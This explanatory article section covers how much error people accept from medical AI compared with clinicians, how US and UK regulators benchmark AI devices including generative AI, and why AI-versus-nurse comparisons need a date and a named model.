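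### How much error people accept

Most surveys find that people want AI to make fewer mistakes than humans. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* after an AI for diagnosing knee arthritis got its first patient wrong at their Copenhagen hospital. They asked staff at a radiology department meeting what error rate they would accept on these X-rays from human readers, and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

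Neither humans nor the AI could have met the lower limit. In an earlier test, the AI was wrong 13% of the time, and human readers disagreed with experts 10% to 14% of the time.

The survey was small and informal, and secretaries voted alongside radiologists. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded one person who would have accepted error rates of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap between the two averages from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

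*Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports on a questionnaire that asked directly about triage. It was mailed to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. In one scenario, a nurse assessing people with chest pain refers 84 of every 100 who have an emergency and 66 of every 100 who don't.

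| | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Unnecessary referrals, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 84 | 66 |
| What physicians required of AI | 95 | 50 |
| What the public required of AI | 100 | 50 |

Both groups wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms, so a developer couldn't satisfy them by making the AI more cautious. An AI that referred 92 of the 100 emergencies would miss half as many as the nurse but still fall short of the physicians' standard. Over 1,000 emergencies, using the nurse instead of this AI would mean 80 more missed emergencies.

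An AI could catch every emergency by calling everyone sick, as Rasmus Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, but the public wanted a limit on false alarms as well as 100% detection. No system could prove that it catches every emergency, because it might miss the next one.

Specialists have high expectations too. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of Australian dermatologists said that an AI's error rate would have to match that of the best-performing dermatologist. Nearly two-thirds of the 161 German surgeons in *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI screening to be at least as good as an average specialist with 10 to 15 years' experience. Few patients who arrive at night with chest pain first see a specialist with that much experience.

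*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* had people with an eye disease rank alternatives, and they showed little of the double standard. They cared most about the error rate and whether the result was checked. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little to them, and they had almost no preference between a human checker and an AI one.

A US experiment also asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary medical visits that involved AI. Accuracy mattered most to them, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. But Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit.

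The form of the question may explain part of the disagreement. People asked how many missed emergencies they would accept from an AI will be reluctant to give any number above zero. Respondents to the Swedish survey did not have to choose between the nurse who misses 16 emergencies and an AI that misses eight, so we don't know how many would have kept the nurse.

These preferences affect how many people would use a tool and how they would react to its first public failure, but they can't show which standard would save the most lives. Patients currently have little say in the standard. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that developers largely set their own performance targets.

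### What regulators compare a device with

US regulators usually compare an AI medical device with an older device. Under a procedure called 510(k), a company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* reports that 1,553 products, or 96.2% of those on the FDA's list of AI devices, took this route.

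The older device may not be the version hospitals now use. The FDA lets some companies agree in advance on how they will update a product. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, a competitor then compares its device with the version before those updates, unless the FDA has separately cleared a later one.

The FDA also has a rule for software that flags urgent scans for radiologists, and it resembles the arrangement in which AI can only raise a rating. According to the text published by FindLaw, the software must run in parallel with standard care and can't remove any scan from the queue. The company must show that the software provides "effective triage", for example by shortening the time before a clinician looks at flagged scans.

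That example measures only patients whose scans the software moves forward. Moving some scans forward pushes others back, so a patient whose stroke the software missed could wait longer than before, just as 980 false alarms would delay the 40 patients the imaginary AI missed. A careful test would also measure the wait for urgent scans the software didn't flag.

The consultancy Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* says the FDA also requires a device that automates a manual task, such as measuring a blood vessel, to do it at least as well as a human or an accepted standard. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes draft FDA guidance that calls for evidence that a device performs reliably for its intended use and a plan to detect any decline in performance.

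The rules for chatbots are unsettled. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA (2026) had published a discussion paper that August asking how to assess such devices. The agency is considering an approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

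Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* (2026) explains that a device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical use. The strictness of the requirements would depend on how independently the device acted and how much its output mattered to the patient's care. A chatbot's advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would presumably matter a great deal, even if the patient made the decision.

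Assessing an AI like a trainee doctor would move the benchmark closer to clinicians, but tests designed for medical students may not catch mistakes that no trainee would make. Confirmation in clinical use would have to catch them. For now, the FDA's discussion paper contains only questions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that the paper isn't guidance and proposes no policy change, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with competing views.

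The UK is also reconsidering its rules. In September, the regulator, the MHRA, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which makes recommendations on devices, accountability and the oversight of AI across the health system. The government said it would respond separately.

### Why a comparison needs a date and a named model

Each AI model should be compared with nurses separately, because a hospital told only that "AI" is better than nurses at triage could buy a model that is worse. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses agreed with the physician's rating for 53.1% of the children, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%.

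AI results also go out of date within months, and o1 was already an old model when the Boston comparison appeared. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes another 2026 study, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised medical products. That result applies to the versions tested, and the makers of the medical products may have changed their underlying models since.

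Clinicians' miss rates change much more slowly than those of AI systems. A trial in 1993 found that emergency departments sent home 2.1% of patients with heart attacks, and the Medicare study found 2.3% for 2007 to 2014. The methods and patients differed, but a human miss rate from ten years ago may still be roughly right, even though an AI result that old would be out of date.

Old test results usually make current AI systems look worse than they are, but this may not be true of a particular product. A company that changes a chatbot's instructions to cut false alarms can unintentionally raise its miss rate. Lenskjold and colleagues note that FDA-approved devices are usually locked, so they give the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one. A test of a locked device stays valid until the maker releases a new version, though the patients may change. With a consumer chatbot,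 people outside the company may not know when a test result no longer applies.

Retesting an AI is feasible, at least with written cases, because it can answer a few hundred vignettes in an afternoon. Nurses would need days and would have to be paid.

The human baseline will need a date too, because clinicians have started using AI themselves. The share of British GPs who said they used general-purpose generative AI rose from 20% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. A study of British GPs at work therefore no longer measures unaided doctors. Researchers who want to compare AI with actual care will have to record which doctors used AI and which model they used.
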